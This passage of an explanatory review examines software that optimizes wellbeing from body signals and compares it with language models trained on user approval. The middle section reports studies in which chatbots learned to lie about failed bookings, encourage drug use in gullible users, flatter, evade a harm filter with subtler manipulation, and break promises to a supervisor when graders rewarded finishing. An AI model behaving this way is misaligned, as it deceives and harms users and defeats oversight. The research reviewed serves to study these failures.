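Heart rate is a sensible target here because it is a standard measure of exertion. But Zahid and colleagues compared their chair only with an unpowered one, so it is unclear whether the learning worked any better than a preset rule that switched the motors on whenever the heart rate got too high.

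### Timing magnetic pulses by brain waves

Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, applied the same kind of learning to brain stimulation. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil sends a brief magnetic pulse through the skull. A pulse over the hand area of the motor cortex makes a hand muscle twitch, and the twitch tends to be larger if the pulse arrives when a local brain rhythm is at its trough or rising. In earlier systems, researchers chose the target point in the cycle in advance, but in this study an agent had to find the best point for each of 25 healthy adults.

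The agent chose among eight points in the cycle, and a separate device predicted when the wave would reach the chosen point. In some sessions, the reward was the average size of the muscle's response minus 1.5 times its size before training, so it was positive only if the response grew by more than half. In others, the reward was higher when the response was smaller. The agent had 400 attempts in each session.

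The agent's choices broadly matched what earlier research would predict. It settled on a rising phase in 19 of the 29 sessions that rewarded large responses, and on a falling phase in 14 of the 22 that rewarded small ones. After training for large responses, pulses at the learned point produced responses about 38% larger than before. Training for small responses did not significantly reduce them, though they were smaller than after training for large ones.

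Half an hour later, responses had grown after both kinds of session, including the kind in which the agent was rewarded for shrinking them. Humaidan and colleagues think the repeated stimulation had strengthened the pathway, regardless of its timing. The agent could not have learned to avoid this, because its reward depended only on the immediate response.

When people returned for another session of the same kind, the agent never settled on the same point as before. Humaidan and colleagues suggest that the best point may change from day to day, but random variation in the twitches could also explain the inconsistency.

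The experiment shows that an agent can learn from brain and muscle signals within a single session. It did not compare the agent's choices with pulses fixed at the rising phase, so it can't show that learning works better than the preset rule it is meant to replace. The researchers also did not test whether anyone moved better afterwards.

### A reward for deep sleep

For sleep, reinforcement learning is still mainly a proposal. *Sleep Modulation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews devices that use sound, electrical currents and other stimuli to improve sleep. Most follow a fixed plan. In an earlier review it cites, only 20 of 148 studies used a closed loop, in which the sleeper's response affects the stimulation.

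Liu and colleagues propose an agent that adjusts the stimulation through the night. Software estimates the probability that the person is in each stage of sleep, and the reward at each moment is:

reward = sum of (weight of each stage × its probability) − penalties

Deeper sleep stages have larger weights, and the penalties are for things like excessive stimulation and brief awakenings. Suppose deep sleep has a weight of 3 and the next lighter stage a weight of 2. If the software estimates a 70% probability of deep sleep and a 30% probability of the lighter stage, the weighted total is 2.7. A penalty of 0.5 for a loud tone would reduce the reward to 2.2.

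The probabilities come from software that classifies the recording, so an agent can get a higher reward by making the recording look like deep sleep, whether or not the person is sleeping more deeply. Electrical stimulation also leaves artefacts in the EEG, and Liu and colleagues describe removing them as a major technical challenge. If some of the remaining artefacts resembled the slow waves of deep sleep, the agent could learn to produce them, much as the Warsaw students learned to tense their muscles.

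The formula also puts no limit on deep sleep. If deep sleep has the largest weight, a night of only deep sleep would earn the highest score, even though people also need REM sleep.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the reward could also include memory performance and how well people feel they function during the day. This would bring the reward closer to what people want from sleep, but the agent would get this information far less often. Software that classifies sleep every 30 seconds produces 960 readings in eight hours, whereas the sleeper might give one report the next day. Liu and colleagues also recommend finding safe and effective settings in monkeys before trying the method in people.

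### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

The best evidence that software can help people by responding to a body signal comes from Parkinson's disease. In conventional deep brain stimulation, electrodes implanted in the brain deliver electrical pulses all day at a steady setting. Adaptive stimulation also records brain activity, often through the same electrodes, and changes the current in response. Many versions track beta activity, which tends to be high when patients are slow and stiff.

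A 2013 trial by Little and colleagues tested eight patients with advanced Parkinson's disease. The device switched on when beta rose above a threshold and off when it fell below. Raters who did not know which setting was in use found that movement improved by 50% with adaptive stimulation and was 27% better than with continuous stimulation. The adaptive current was on less than half the time.

The trial also included stimulation that switched on and off at random. Patients did better when the timing followed their own beta activity, so intermittent current alone does not explain the benefit. Neurofeedback for ADHD failed this comparison. The trial's main weakness is that the tests were short and took place soon after surgery.

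Oehrn and colleagues tested adaptive stimulation in everyday life in a trial published in 2024. They first looked for the brain signal that best tracked each patient's remaining symptoms, and chose a faster rhythm than beta. Four men then alternated between adaptive stimulation and their usual continuous setting without knowing which they were getting. Their most bothersome symptoms took up less of the day with the adaptive setting. Four patients are too few to show how well the method works in general. In February 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration approved an adaptive system made by Medtronic.

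These trials differ from most of the wellbeing devices in two ways. First, the electrodes record from the same network that the current acts on, and that network helps control movement, so there are few causal steps between the signal and the symptom. Second, the researchers measured symptoms directly rather than treating lower beta as proof of success. Direct measurement matters because beta is a poor guide to tremor, which got worse in some of the patients who learned to suppress beta in the basketball game.

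In these trials, researchers chose the signal, the threshold and the range of current, and the device followed their rule rather than learning its own. The software therefore decides very little in the most successful systems that choose their own stimulus.

### Devices and prototypes in late 2026

Consumer products are less well tested, and descriptions of them often don't make clear whether they learn or follow a rule. *Scientists develop device to reduce stress* (Kim, 2026) describes SONA, a device worn on the ear that electrically stimulates a branch of the vagus nerve. It repeatedly measures HRV and breathing and adjusts the stimulation, both within a session and from one session to the next. This description could fit an agent that learns what works for each wearer or a preset rule, such as reducing the current when HRV falls.

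SONA's founder, Jane Ollis, says that stimulation shifted HRV towards rest in every healthy volunteer in the company's early studies, and that people with tinnitus, chronic pain and Parkinson's disease reported improvements. The sham-controlled studies meant to show that personalization is responsible for these effects are still to come.

Ollis makes a reasonable argument for adjusting the dose. In earlier studies, ear stimulation had inconsistent effects on HRV, which she attributes to giving everyone the same dose. She cites a migraine trial in which people had 7.0 fewer headache days a month with stimulation at 1 hertz and 3.3 fewer at 25 hertz. This suggests that the dose matters, but everyone in each group got the same frequency, so the result supports setting the device to 1 hertz for everybody at least as well as it supports personalization.

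SONA also guides the wearer's breathing during the session. The psychiatrist Mintimer Missarov told Kim that slow breathing may account for most of any rise in HRV. The software may also wrongly attribute a rise caused by breathing to a change in the current. Missarov knows of no evidence that adaptive stimulation improves sleep more than fixed stimulation from the same device.

Neurable's headphones mostly let the wearer choose how to respond. The Neurable One has 12 EEG sensors and gives feedback on focus and fatigue, according to White (2026), in *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift*. Pero (2026), in *Neurable’s Wireless Headphones Track How Close Your Brain Is to Burnout*, reports that it also estimates "capacity", or how much longer the wearer can focus before burning out. This is biofeedback, since the wearer decides whether to take a break.

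Cooper (2026), in *Neurable One review*, credits the headphones with improving focus, but a single reviewer who knows what the device is for can't separate its effect from the effect of expecting it to work. Neurable has also developed a gaming headset meant to "prime" a player's focus. Barr (2026), in *I Let a Brain-Scanning Headset 'Prime' My Focus*, raises the more basic problem of how to measure whether a player is truly focused.

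UbiMyTherapist, a prototype from the University of Ottawa, is closer in ambition to a wellbeing optimizer. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes an assistant that detects distress and offers support before the user asks. But the evaluation, with 24 people, tested only conversations started by the user. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*, the team plans to add live interventions triggered by the watch.

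In *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, Al Ghoul (2026) had participants compare the prototype with three simpler versions based on the same language model, GPT-4o. Adding psychological source material, the user's history and a record of their emotional states made the conversations seem more empathetic and personal. The study measured participants' opinions of the conversations, not whether they felt better in the following weeks.

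Shimgekar and colleagues connected a stress chatbot to a smart ring and ran it for four weeks. A fixed procedure compared each day's ring data with the person's own average and classed any change under 5% as stable. A language model then used these comparisons and the conversation to recommend one of 48 coping skills. The chatbot did not learn from its results, because no reward made it more likely to repeat a suggestion that had lowered someone's stress. This makes it less adaptive, but also less likely to discover a shortcut.

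### What an agent would pick

An agent could go wrong even if its sensor worked perfectly. Suppose Anna's watch suggests one activity every evening, and its reward is the change in a recovery score based on her heart rate and HRV. The watch can't observe how the evening affects her wellbeing.

| Activity | Change in score | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Paced breathing | +3 | +0.5 |
| Lying still | +2 | 0 |
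| Dinner with friends | −1 | +2 |

*All numbers are invented.*

The agent tries each activity a few times and settles on paced breathing. Anna's score rises by 3 points and her wellbeing by 0.5, so the company can truthfully report that both improved. But dinner with friends would have raised her wellbeing four times as much. If the agent kept choosing at random on 5% of evenings, as PulseRide's did by the end of training, it would suggest dinner about six times a year.

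Now suppose the designers notice that slow breathing inflates the score and remove it from the list. The agent switches to having Anna lie still, the next-best way to raise the score. The score still rises by 2 points, but Anna's wellbeing no longer improves. Removing slow breathing has made her worse off, because it did her some good even though it inflated the score.

Also removing lying still from the agent's options might not help. If the agent can suggest nothing, which leaves the score unchanged, it will do that before it suggests a dinner that lowers it by a point. More training won't help either, since the agent has already found the best action for its reward. It would choose dinner only if the reward included something that dinner improves, such as Anna's own account of her week. Using her account would create other problems, as training language models on users' approval can.

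### What a correlation of 0.3 can promise

The example is unfavorable to the agent because the activity that is best for Anna is the only one that lowers her score. Real body signals can carry useful information. In *Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback* (Natarajan and Sajda, 2026), software used heart rate, breathing, sweat and pupil size to estimate how aroused 16 adults were as they flew a simulated aircraft through shrinking rings. Given one easy moment and one hard one, the software could tell which was which about 93% of the time.

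Predicting how well people flew was much harder. Pilots tended to miss a ring sooner when their arousal was above the best range for longer, but the correlation was only about 0.3 in magnitude. Performance was best at a medium level of arousal, so software that kept lowering arousal would eventually make people fly worse. Natarajan and Sajda analysed old recordings, and next want to test vagus nerve stimulation timed by this signal.

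A correlation of 0.3 sounds respectable, but it promises little. Suppose a proxy and wellbeing have this correlation and are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and a straight line describes the relationship between them. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the best prediction is:

expected wellbeing = correlation × proxy = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6

If the proxy's correlation with wellbeing is 0.3, people whose proxy is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of people, are on average only 0.6 standard deviations above average in wellbeing. Their wellbeing varies around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, so about 26% of them would have below-average wellbeing.

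A real stress score can be a far weaker predictor. In the large student study, the association between Garmin's score and felt stress in the same person was 0.026. By the same calculation, a score two standard deviations below a student's average predicts felt stress only 0.05 standard deviations below average.

Even the figure of 0.6 applies only to people who happen to have a high proxy, and it doesn't predict what will happen if software raises it. Suppose the correlation exists because good sleep improves both HRV and mood. A high HRV then suggests that Anna slept well, so she is probably in a better mood than usual. If the watch raises her HRV by slowing her breathing, she hasn't slept any more, so her mood will improve only if the slower breathing itself helps, which the correlation doesn't show. If the watch raises her HRV by keeping her home from a dinner she would have enjoyed, her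 mood may get worse.

The software's own actions also make the proxy less informative. Suppose half of Anna's high readings now come from an exercise that does nothing for her mood, and she does it on otherwise average days. On days with a reading two standard deviations above average, her mood will then be about 0.3 standard deviations better than usual, half of what the original correlation predicted.

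## Language models trained on users' approval

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is a measured human response, like a heart rate, and a developer can train a language model to get more of them. The rating records whether the user liked the answer at that moment, which is only a proxy for whether the answer helped. Researchers have done little training on body signals so far, but developers have trained chatbots on users' approval for years, so results from that training are available.

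### A chatbot rewarded for thumbs-ups

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3 8B, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, other language models played users who talked to the model and rated its replies. Training then made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely. The next round used the updated model.

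| Setting | What the simulated users approved of | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage them |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The chatbot, if they went ahead and enjoyed it | Leave out the harms, so that more of them went ahead |
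| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, despite the earlier safety training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed it too. The booking case shows how approval can differ from benefit. A user who is told that the flight is booked gives the rating while still satisfied, and learns only at the airport that it was not booked.

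In a further experiment, only a small share of the therapy-style users, just 2% in one version, rewarded harmful encouragement. The model saw a short description of each user, and the descriptions of these susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else proper advice, because that combination earned the most approval. It also identified the susceptible users when the description didn't mention gullibility. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a susceptible user.

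Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, and both worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned a tactic that was harder to spot, discouraging people from travelling with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

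Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) mostly did not detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did not make the therapy-style conversations much safer.

When the researchers let a trained model write private reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. Even so, a developer couldn't take the model's stated concern for a user's wellbeing as evidence that it was helping.

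This is an early result from small models and simulated users. The researchers wrote those users to be pleased by bad behaviour, and they concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users who respond this way would be enough to produce the bad behaviour.

### An update that users liked

A milder case occurred in a real product five months later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

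OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

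Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' judgment over the testers'. The user trial was poorly suited to revealing the problem because it relied largely on ratings and preferences, much the same kind of measure that the training had optimized.

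The episode can't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and this account is the company's own early assessment. It does show that a reward can be useful as one of several but harmful when it is given more weight. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### What real people's ratings teach a model

Later work filled the biggest gap in the 2024 experiment by using real people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained a small Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbots. Two years later, 530 of those people talked to four models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the two models trained on ratings about 4 and 6 points higher than the same model without this training.

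On 10-point scales, the training also raised the model's sycophancy by 0.50 and its relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend instead of a tool, by 0.63. People rewarded both, but they rewarded specific, concrete answers about twice as much as sycophantic ones, and the training increased specificity too. The model therefore learned something useful along with the flattery, and the drift was far milder than in the simulations. One likely reason is that Kirk and colleagues trained on a fixed set of old ratings, so users could not reward new behaviors that the model tried during training.

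Even a small drift could matter over time. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people who used the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it, but people in the Llama experiment judged each conversation after only a few minutes.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how well simulated users can replace real ones. GPT-4o role-played each participant using that person's actual conversations and picked their favourite of the four models 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. The simulation got the overall order of the models nearly right, so simulated users may be adequate for showing a general tendency but not for predicting how a particular person will react.

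Ratings from everyday use are consistent with the simulation results. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that training models to win over simulated customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

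Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a slight taste for agreement can grow. In the standard theory, training reweights the answers that a model would already give:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the optimization. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and raters' preferences give agreement one extra point of reward. With the same rater preferences, the optimized model agrees about 40% of the time at a β of 1 and 83% of the time at a β of 3. If the original model never agreed with the false belief, the optimized model wouldn't either.

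Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising. To do this, a developer must know which shortcut to penalize and be able to detect it. Agreement with a false claim is fairly easy to define, but other shortcuts can go undetected, as when the Warsaw team's software missed students' muscle tension.

### Learning what the grader wants

Training could also teach a model to work out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards and then do that, which is a more general habit than flattery. This habit is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model aiming for a high score behaves the same as one trying to do the task.

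In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding job.

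The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader.

The researchers found the same trend with trivial coding style choices, where neither option was better. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more often on average, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Their response to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little. These versions had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how the released o3 behaves.

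The graders in this run were automated, so the study is not direct evidence about users' approval. It is still relevant to body signals because language models are trained on text about them. Unlike the wheelchair's learning software, which had no information about hearts beyond its readings, a chatbot that inferred it was being scored on HRV would not need trial and error to discover that slow breathing raises it.

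### Emotions and body signals as rewards

Some researchers already train chatbots on simulated users' emotion scores. In *RLVER* (2025), a language model plays a user and updates a score from 0 to 100 for the user's emotional state after each reply. The final score is the chatbot's reward. *PERM* (2026) rewards replies that the person seeking help would probably take well. It combines this score with two others so that one low score pulls down the total, and it subtracts points when a simulated bystander rates the conversation poorly. This should reduce the reward for pure flattery, although language models still do all the scoring.

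Training on real brain signals has mostly involved machines that move, such as cars. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) trains software to predict people's EEG responses from images of a road, then uses the predictions as part of a driving agent's reward. The agent can train without anyone wearing electrodes, but it can also exploit any errors in the predictions. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes adding brain recordings to the human ratings used to train language models, but has not tried it.

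Two experiments have used body signals to steer a model without retraining it. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded ten people's EEG as they looked at AI-generated pictures. Software learned to tell from the EEG whether a person was satisfied, and was right about 81% of the time. When it detected dissatisfaction, the system rewrote the request and generated a new picture. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory pictures rose from 65% to 92%.

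Much of that gain might have come from the extra attempts alone. The researchers compared the final pictures with the first ones and had no sham condition in which someone else's EEG triggered the retries.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion by having 24 people in virtual reality headsets argue with a chatbot that opposed one of their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants didn't know about this during the first two conversations.

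During those conversations, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position 53% of the time with the signals and 26% without them.

The physiological signals may not explain why the chatbot was more persuasive, because the version without the data also lacked the instructions to adapt. The chatbot with both also asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, which could be more persuasive regardless of the listener's heart rate. A yoked control, in which the chatbot receives the same instructions but another person's heart rate, would show whether the listener's own signals matter.

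### How far the comparison holds

Ratings caused trouble in these cases because they record a reaction in the moment and vary between people in ways a model can learn. Body signals share both features. A chatbot that learned to identify the 2% of users who approve of bad advice could also learn to identify the people whose heart rate falls when it tells them to cancel their plans.

Body signals are harder to fake than ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses a brain response to perceived errors as a robot's reward, partly because the response is involuntary. An involuntary signal protects against people who rate dishonestly to steer a model, and against a polite thumbs-up for a dull answer. It would not have prevented the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found, because their simulated users really did approve of the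 harmful replies. People can also change some body signals at will, for example by breathing slowly.

A bigger difference is that physiological readings are noisier than ratings. A thumbs-up refers to a particular answer, while a pulse also responds to coffee and stairs. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% reliability takes about 85 readings, but an association as weak as the 0.026 between Garmin's score and students' felt stress takes about 11,600. One person giving four readings a day would need eight years to provide that many, while a company with a million users, each giving one reading an hour, could collect them in less than a minute.

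Noise in the measurements might make it harder for a system to learn shortcuts, but large amounts of data remove much of that protection, because averaging reduces random errors without removing systematic ones. If advice to lie down lowers nearly everyone's heart rate, more data will make that shortcut easier to find.

The clearest advantage of ratings over sensing is consent. A user decides whether to press the thumbs-up button each time, but doesn't decide on each sensor reading, even after agreeing to sensing in general. Telling people about the sensing may not help much. One of Wei's participants, who knew about it by then, said of the chatbot and the signal, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

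Kirk and colleagues asked people about six ways of personalizing a chatbot. People found explicit ratings and stated preferences the most acceptable, and physiological responses among the least. Someone who can't speak or type might rank them differently. Zhang and colleagues designed their system for people with conditions such as motor neurone disease, for whom a brain signal could be one of the few ways left to reject an answer.

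## What the cases predict for AI wellbeing optimizers

A wellbeing optimizer is software that chooses actions to improve a measured state of its user. Nobody seems to have run a long sham-controlled trial of one that learns from body signals, so predictions have to come from related cases.

One of these cases is among the better results for neurofeedback. In *Neurofeedback of Slow Cortical Potentials in Children with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, 150 children had 25 sessions of feedback on either slow shifts in the brain's electrical activity or a shoulder muscle. Only the children who got brain feedback learned to control the brain signal. Their parents reported 0.57 standard deviations more improvement than the other parents did, or 0.40 if children without a final rating are counted as unchanged. Teachers reported no such advantage.

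| Case and signal | Who or what optimized | Did the signal move? | Did the outcome beat sham? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues: theta/beta ratio, ADHD | Child | Barely | No | Encouragement, practice and expectation |
| Wang and colleagues: upper alpha, ADHD | Child, with a target refitted by software | Yes | Not for symptoms, but yes for speed on two tests | The rhythm is many steps from behaviour at home |
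| Slow brain shifts, ADHD | Child | Yes | Beat muscle feedback for parents, not for teachers | Unclear |
| He and colleagues: beta bursts, healthy adults | Participant | Yes | Yes, for reaction time | The motor cortex issues the command to move |
| *Better than sham?*: sensorimotor rhythm, insomnia | Patient | Only during sessions | No | Care from staff and expectation |
| HIRREM: brain activity turned into tones, insomnia | Software following a rule | Heart and circulation measures improved | Yes, in questionnaires and diaries | Unclear |
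| *Beware*: beta, healthy students | Student | The reading rose in half of them, through muscle tension | Not in students' own ratings | Muscles are easier to control |
| Fincham and colleagues: breathing pace | Participant following a recording | Nobody checked | No | A daily exercise that seemed likely to work |
| Little and colleagues: beta, Parkinson's disease | Device following a rule | Beta was the trigger, not the measure of success | Yes, against random timing | The current acts on the network that controls movement |
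| PulseRide: heart rate | Software that learns | Yes | No sham group | Motors directly reduce exertion |
| Williams and colleagues: simulated users' ratings | Training of a language model | Yes | No sham group, and the advice got worse | Users approved before any harm appeared |

These cases are not a random sample, so we can learn little from counting successes and failures. The most convincing improvements over a sham control came when the signal came from the motor system and the outcome was movement. For sleep, stress and ADHD symptoms, the usual result was no difference from the sham, and the two exceptions rely on ratings and diaries. None of the cases combines software that learns, a wellbeing outcome and a sham control, so the percentages in the predictions below are rough judgements.

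### 1. Large gains that a sham would match

People will probably report feeling much better after using an optimizer, even one that responds to somebody else's body, because nonspecific effects help in both cases. Wang and colleagues suggest several such effects that may have helped their sham group. Parents hoped for a change, children practised sitting still and paying attention for nearly an hour, and staff praised the children's effort and gave them tips such as taking a deep breath.

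In the theta/beta, insomnia and slow-breathing trials, the treatment and control groups did about equally well. Siebieszuk and colleagues note that both groups in the breathing trial were still better off at the four-week follow-up. Equal results don't always mean that the sham was inert. *Neurofeedback and the Neural Representation of Self* reports that the insomnia patients also learned to raise their brain activity at 15 to 20 hertz during the sham sessions.

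The link is more certain than the size of the gain. People using only a device such as a watch may improve less because they lack the encouraging adult a clinic provides, though a chatbot could supply some of that encouragement.

An AI wellbeing optimizer will probably do about as well as a sham version on broad outcomes such as stress and mood (about 80% confidence). This prediction would be wrong if the real version beat the sham by at least 0.3 standard deviations in a large blinded trial and another team replicated the result.

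### 2. Signals raised by shortcuts

An optimizer tends to find the easiest way to raise the measure it is rewarded for, often without producing the benefit that measure is meant to track. In the Warsaw experiment, half of the students rewarded for beta activity raised the reading with their muscles. When Williams and colleagues filtered out a chatbot's lies about bookings, it learned to talk people out of travelling. An agent rewarded for high heart rate variability (HRV) could raise the reading by slowing the user's breathing, or by suggesting that they lie down shortly before the watch takes a measurement.

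The danger of a shortcut depends on how many actions the software can take. PulseRide could only switch its motors on and off, which left little room for one. Software that chooses freely among many suggestions and reads a signal with several causes will probably find a shortcut (about 90% confidence). It would count against this prediction if such a system ran for months and most of the rise in its signal remained after researchers accounted for breathing, posture, muscle tension and activity.

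### 3. Signals that move without benefit

Even a real change in the signal may not help the user, because a signal can accompany a good state without producing it, and the same reading can be good at one moment and bad at another.

Enriquez-Geppert, Krc and colleagues (2025) describe this problem with theta in *Theta/Beta Ratio Neurofeedback Effects on Resting and Task-Related Theta Activity*. High theta at rest goes with drowsiness, but a brief rise at the front of the head during a task goes with better mental control, such as noticing one's own mistakes. Training that lowered theta at all times might therefore suppress activity a child needs. The researchers looked for this in recordings from the 142-child ADHD trial, but the training had not reduced theta at rest, and the results during the task were inconclusive.

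The upper-alpha trial supports the prediction most clearly, and beta bursts are the main counterexample. Confidence in the prediction should be about 75% for general wellbeing, and much lower where the signal directly controls the outcome, as the baroreflex does with blood pressure. A randomized trial would refute the prediction if people assigned to raise a signal felt clearly better a month later than people assigned to lower it.

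### 4. Scores that change how users feel

False sleep scores changed how alert people with insomnia felt on the same day. A wellbeing score, accurate or not, will probably also change how users feel, through the same mix of expectation and attention. A high stress score could also worry the wearer, which would speed up the heart and raise the next score. No experiment described here has tested this feedback loop.

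Confidence in a same-day effect should be about 85% for people who already worry about their sleep or stress, and closer to 50% for an effect that lasts for months in ordinary users. The second estimate is lower because a single false score did not affect healthy sleepers over the following week, and because people may learn to ignore a score that often seems wrong. The prediction would be wrong if people who saw inflated scores for several weeks felt no different from people who saw deflated ones.

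### 5. Reliance on the device

Neurofeedback gives only weak support for this prediction, because patients mostly kept their gains after training. But those patients had practised something, while a person whose software picks the right sound or electrical current each night may have learned nothing that would help without it. Someone who uses the device all day also gets no practice at managing without it.

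The evidence that people can end up worse off than if they had never started comes mainly from Etkin's page-count experiment, which lasted only minutes.

There is perhaps a 65% chance that most of the benefit of automatically chosen stimuli would fade within weeks of stopping, and perhaps a 25% chance that the average user would end up worse off than someone who had never used the device. If people randomly assigned to give up an optimizer after six months kept most of their gains, both worries would look exaggerated.

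### 6. Users steered away from worthwhile but arousing activities

This prediction is an inference from how stress scores work. Neurofeedback trials did not test it, because the researchers decided what participants did during a session and the software had no influence over whether participants went to a party that evening.

Software rewarded for lowering a stress score would have an incentive to discourage first dates and dinners with friends. It could do so just by suggesting a quiet evening slightly more often, or by mentioning how tired the user looked after the last party.

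The software's recommendations depend heavily on the period over which it counts reward. Exercise raises heart rate for an hour but can lower resting heart rate over months, so an agent that counted reward over months might recommend it. A longer period would not lead the agent to recommend an activity that the sensors never register as good, such as an exciting but exhausting trip.

Confidence in this prediction should be about 60% for a system rewarded only for low arousal, and lower for one that also asks people what they value. It should not be higher because users can ignore suggestions and designers can anticipate the problem. The prediction would be wrong if people given such a system saw friends, exercised and travelled as often as people given random suggestions.

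### Reward misspecification in meditation wearables

Bose (2026), in *Why Meditation Wearables Fail*, reaches several of these conclusions by argument. Joy Bose, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, borrows the idea of reward misspecification from AI research, where it means rewarding a learner for something other than what the designer wants. With a meditation headband, the learner is the user's brain and the reward is a pleasant sound or a good score. The formula is:

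arg max over π of E[R_proxy] ≠ arg max over π of E[V_target]

Here π is a policy, a way of behaving during sessions. R_proxy is the device's score, V_target is the benefit the user wants, E is the average, and "arg max" is the policy with the highest average. In words, the behaviour that earns the best average score is not the behaviour that benefits the user most on average.

Bose derives three failures from this gap. In proxy mismatch, the signal does not match the benefit in the first place, as when drowsiness counts as calm. In strategy shortcutting, the user finds an easier way to produce the signal, such as holding the jaw in a certain position or breathing at the right pace while planning a shopping list. In transfer failure, the skill does not carry over to practice without the device.

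The proposed remedy has four design criteria:

1. Detect one thing that sensors can measure reliably, for which Bose chooses the moment when the mind starts to wander.
2. Play a neutral cue when that happens, and never reward a calm state.
3. Use only half-second stretches of EEG to time the cue, because heart and breathing measures respond too slowly.
4. Judge success by whether people catch their wandering minds sooner when they practise without the device.

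According to Bose, no current product meets all four, though a prototype would cost about $450. If a device also stimulates the brain or a nerve, Bose wants the user to set the strength with a physical control, so that software cannot keep adjusting the current to improve a score. That would prevent much of the automatic adjustment that adaptive stimulators are designed for, including in the Parkinson's devices that have the best evidence.

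The paper presents no new data, and the formula does not show how much good optimizing for the score does compared with having no device, which a buyer needs to know. The policy that is best for the score can differ from the one that is best for the user even when optimizing for the score does some good, as paced breathing did in the invented example of Anna's watch.

People are also often much worse than Bose assumes at finding the most efficient path to a reward. Half of the Warsaw students rewarded for increasing beta showed no specific rise in it.

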